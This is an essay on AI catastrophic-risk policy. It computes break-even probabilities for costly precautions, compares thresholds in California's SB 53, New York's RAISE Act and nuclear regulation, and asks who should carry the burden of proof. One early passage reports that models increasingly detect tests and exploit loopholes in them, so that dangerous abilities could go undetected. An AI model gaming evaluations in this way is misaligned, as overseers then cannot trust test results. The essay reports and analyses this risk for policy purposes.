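The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem as an "evidence dilemma" because AI changes quickly while evidence about its risks arrives slowly. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, and those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, chaired the report, and more than a hundred experts helped to produce it.

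Bengio and colleagues also report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed despite good test results. But they judged from evidence published before December 2025 that the systems of the day could not escape human control. They recommend no particular policy, so a government can't use their dilemma to decide how likely a disaster must be before a precaution is worthwhile.

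### The break-even probability

A short calculation can give an answer. Let p be the probability of a disaster if nobody takes the precaution, and L the loss if it happens. A precaution that costs C and cuts the risk by a fraction r lowers the expected loss from pL to p(1 − r)L, a saving of prL. It is worth its cost when prL is greater than C, so the break-even probability is:

p = C ÷ (r × L)

Suppose that a precaution costs $100 billion and cuts the risk by 20%, and that a government values each life at $1 million. If the disaster would kill 830 million people, the loss is $830 trillion, and 20% of that is $166 trillion. The precaution breaks even if the probability of the disaster is $100 billion ÷ $166 trillion, or 0.06%.

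| Deaths | Loss at $1 million per life | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $1 trillion | 50% |
| 830 million (10%) | $830 trillion | 0.06% |
| 4.15 billion (50%) | $4,150 trillion | 0.012% |
| 8.3 billion (everyone) | $8,300 trillion | 0.006% |

Larger disasters therefore require more evidence to believe in, but a lower probability to justify action. A disaster that kills a million people is the easiest to believe in, but it would need a 50% probability to justify this precaution by itself. That threshold depends on the value assigned to a life. American regulators use more than $13 million, which lowers the threshold, the first figure in the last column, to just under 4%.

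If the toll is 10% of humanity, the median LEAP expert's estimate of 0.3% by 2030 is five times the break-even probability, and the tournament superforecasters' 0.01% is a sixth of it. Which estimate is used can therefore determine whether spending $100 billion is justified. Even the forum commenter's 1 in 10 million would justify spending up to $166 million to cut extinction risk by the same 20%.

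The cost of a precaution and the number of lives at stake are usually easier to estimate than the reduction in risk, assumed here to be 20%. If the precaution cut the risk by only 1%, the break-even probability for a 10% death toll would rise to 1.2%. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that even the risk without precautions is hard to estimate. Companies try to make their systems controllable because customers want controllable products, so nobody can observe AI development without any safety work.

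A precaution could also backfire, and Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions on AI development probably would. Suppose a measure has a two-thirds chance of cutting the risk by 20% and a one-third chance of raising it by 20%. The average cut is then 6.7%, and the break-even probability triples to 0.18%. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the average cut is zero, and no probability of disaster would justify the measure.

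### Tiny probabilities and enormous losses

The formula has a well-known weakness. Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same reasoning in arguments about AI. If everyone's life is at stake and the spending would cut the risk by 20%, a 1% probability would justify spending up to $16.6 trillion, about a seventh of the world's yearly output, and a 0.01% probability would justify up to $166 billion. A forecaster's record cannot show which probability is right, so on this view the formula bases spending on a guess.

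Counting only people now alive answers part of the objection because it keeps the loss finite, whereas counting all future generations can make almost any probability large enough to justify action. A break-even probability of 0.06%, or about 1 in 1,700, is also within the range of risks that governments already act on, since many countries require seat belts to reduce a yearly risk of death smaller than that.

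Calculating expected loss doesn't help if the probability has no basis. Somebody could put 0.06% on an alien invasion and demand $100 billion for defences. A government that ranked a hundred speculative dangers by expected loss would tend to put the most exaggerated ones at the top. It could protect itself by requiring evidence for at least some steps in the chain of events leading to each disaster, and by checking whether the precaution is still justified at the low end of the probability range.

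An assessment of a precaution should also compare it with other ways to save lives. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that the best charities can save a life for several thousand dollars. If $100 billion could save lives elsewhere at $5,000 each, it would save 20 million people, and the break-even probability for a catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity would be 12%. That threshold is too strict, because charities could not save lives at that price with so much money, but it shows how much the break-even probability depends on the alternative use of the money.

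Some precautions can be justified without estimating AI risk. *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* cites a 2019 report from a group convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank. The report warned of a pathogen that could kill 50 to 80 million people, and estimated that adequate preparation would cost most countries $1 to $2 per person per year. That would be $8 billion to $17 billion a year worldwide, or roughly $100 billion over a decade.

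If the preparation cut the risk by 20% and a pandemic would kill 50 million people, the break-even probability would be 1% per decade. Marani and colleagues estimate that an epidemic at least as intense as the 1918 influenza occurs once in 400 years, which is a probability of 2.5% per decade. Natural diseases alone would therefore justify the spending, and any risk from AI-designed pathogens would strengthen the case.

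AI Snake Oil's *AI as Normal Technology*, also by Narayanan and Kapoor, recommends this kind of resilience, along with research to reduce uncertainty, over drastic measures to control superintelligence. The formula shows how valuable research could be. Suppose a government thinks it equally likely that the chance of a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity is 1% or 0.001%. If it has to decide now, it should buy the $100 billion precaution, because the average, about 0.5%, is well above 0.06%. A study that settled the question first would have a 50% chance of saving it the $100 billion, so the study would be worth almost $50 billion. This supports their preference for research but not their advice against drastic measures, because the government should act on the average until the study is finished.

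### Thresholds already in force

Lawmakers and companies have had to decide which disasters are large enough to plan for, and none chose a figure near 10% of humanity.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

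The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers harms that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's thresholds for biological weapons depend on what a model can help people do rather than on a number of deaths.

| Rule | Deaths or serious injuries | A 10% toll is larger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 | About 17 million |
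| RAISE Act, as first passed | 100 or more | 8.3 million |
| OpenAI's framework, 2025 | Thousands | About 400,000, taking 2,000 deaths |

Someone who thinks extinction by AI is absurd can therefore support all three rules. The rules require planning, reporting or safeguards, which cost far less than $100 billion, so preventing a much smaller disaster can justify them. They may reduce the risk of larger disasters too, because an outbreak that kills millions starts with the same steps as one that kills fifty.

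The laws have gaps, however. SB 53 counts only incidents in which a model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escapes control. The false missile warning that killed 200 million people in the earlier example would therefore not count. SB 53 also sets a minimum size for the harm but no minimum probability, and lawyers could argue at length about what is foreseeable and material.

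In 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted a numerical goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of dying in an accident, which is an added risk of about 1 in 2 million a year. Applied to AI and the average person, the same goal would limit the chance of a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity to 1 in 200,000 a year, or 0.005% per decade. That is one-twelfth of the 0.06% break-even probability for a precaution that lasts a decade. The LEAP experts' median forecast is more than a hundred times the 0.005% limit.

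In MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), Neil Thompson, who directs MIT FutureTech, similarly said that nuclear power and aviation would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe as intolerable, but he gave no figures for either industry. American guidelines aim to keep the chance of a large early release of radiation below about 1 in 100,000 per reactor per year. If all of the world's 440 or so reactors just met that standard, the chance of at least one such release in five years would be 2.2%. A release that large could cost more than $100 billion, as the Fukushima accident did, which is enough to count as catastrophic in the Delphi study Thompson was describing.

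Thompson is therefore right, but the gap for a whole industry is about fivefold, much smaller than a comparison with one reactor would suggest. Reactor engineers also have an accepted way to estimate their 1 in 100,000. A similar limit for AI would be hard to enforce until people agree how to calculate whether a company has met it.

### Who should carry the burden

Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on people who want restrictions. They argue that a democracy should not limit freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject", and that restrictions harm some people more than others. For example, a ban on releasing model weights would hurt the companies and researchers who build on them. They therefore scrutinise possible overestimates of the risk much more than underestimates.

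This is a good argument against expensive and coercive measures. But people exposed to a risk can also reasonably reject a developer's belief that its system is safe, and nobody has asked for their consent. According to MIT Sloan, Peter Slattery, another of the Delphi researchers, said that the people best placed to reduce the risks are not those most likely to suffer from them. Russell wants a licensing system like those for aviation and medicine, in which a company must show that its product is safe enough before releasing it to the public.

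Neither developers nor critics can prove whether a superintelligence that hasn't been built would take over and kill people. Requiring developers to prove safety would therefore amount to a ban, and requiring critics to prove danger would amount to permission. The break-even calculation is more useful here because it requires more evidence for costlier measures, so reporting rules need little and a worldwide halt to AI development needs a great deal.

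Developers can reasonably carry more of the burden of proof for biological misuse, because tests are possible. Anthropic already accepts some of it, and tightened the protections on Claude Opus 4 without waiting for proof of danger. But Anthropic judges itself and can change its own rules. This year it dropped a pledge to halt development if it failed to control the risks, arguing that less cautious rivals would otherwise dominate the industry. That is a reason to adopt a rule that binds every company instead of letting each one decide.

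Companies also hold most of the evidence. Anthropic removed the most important data from METR's November report, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing it could have helped competitors. One sceptic of runaway AI progress complained that the report was "missing too much". Ajeya Cotra of METR, who fears that AI could soon overpower humanity, agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better concrete evidence. Anthropic has said that it will give six METR staff access similar to an employee's, but Mother Jones notes that such access is still at the companies' discretion. A law could require developers to show their data to independent examiners, however large or small people think the risk is. Without such a law, if critics had to prove danger, the companies would decide whether critics could see the evidence they needed.
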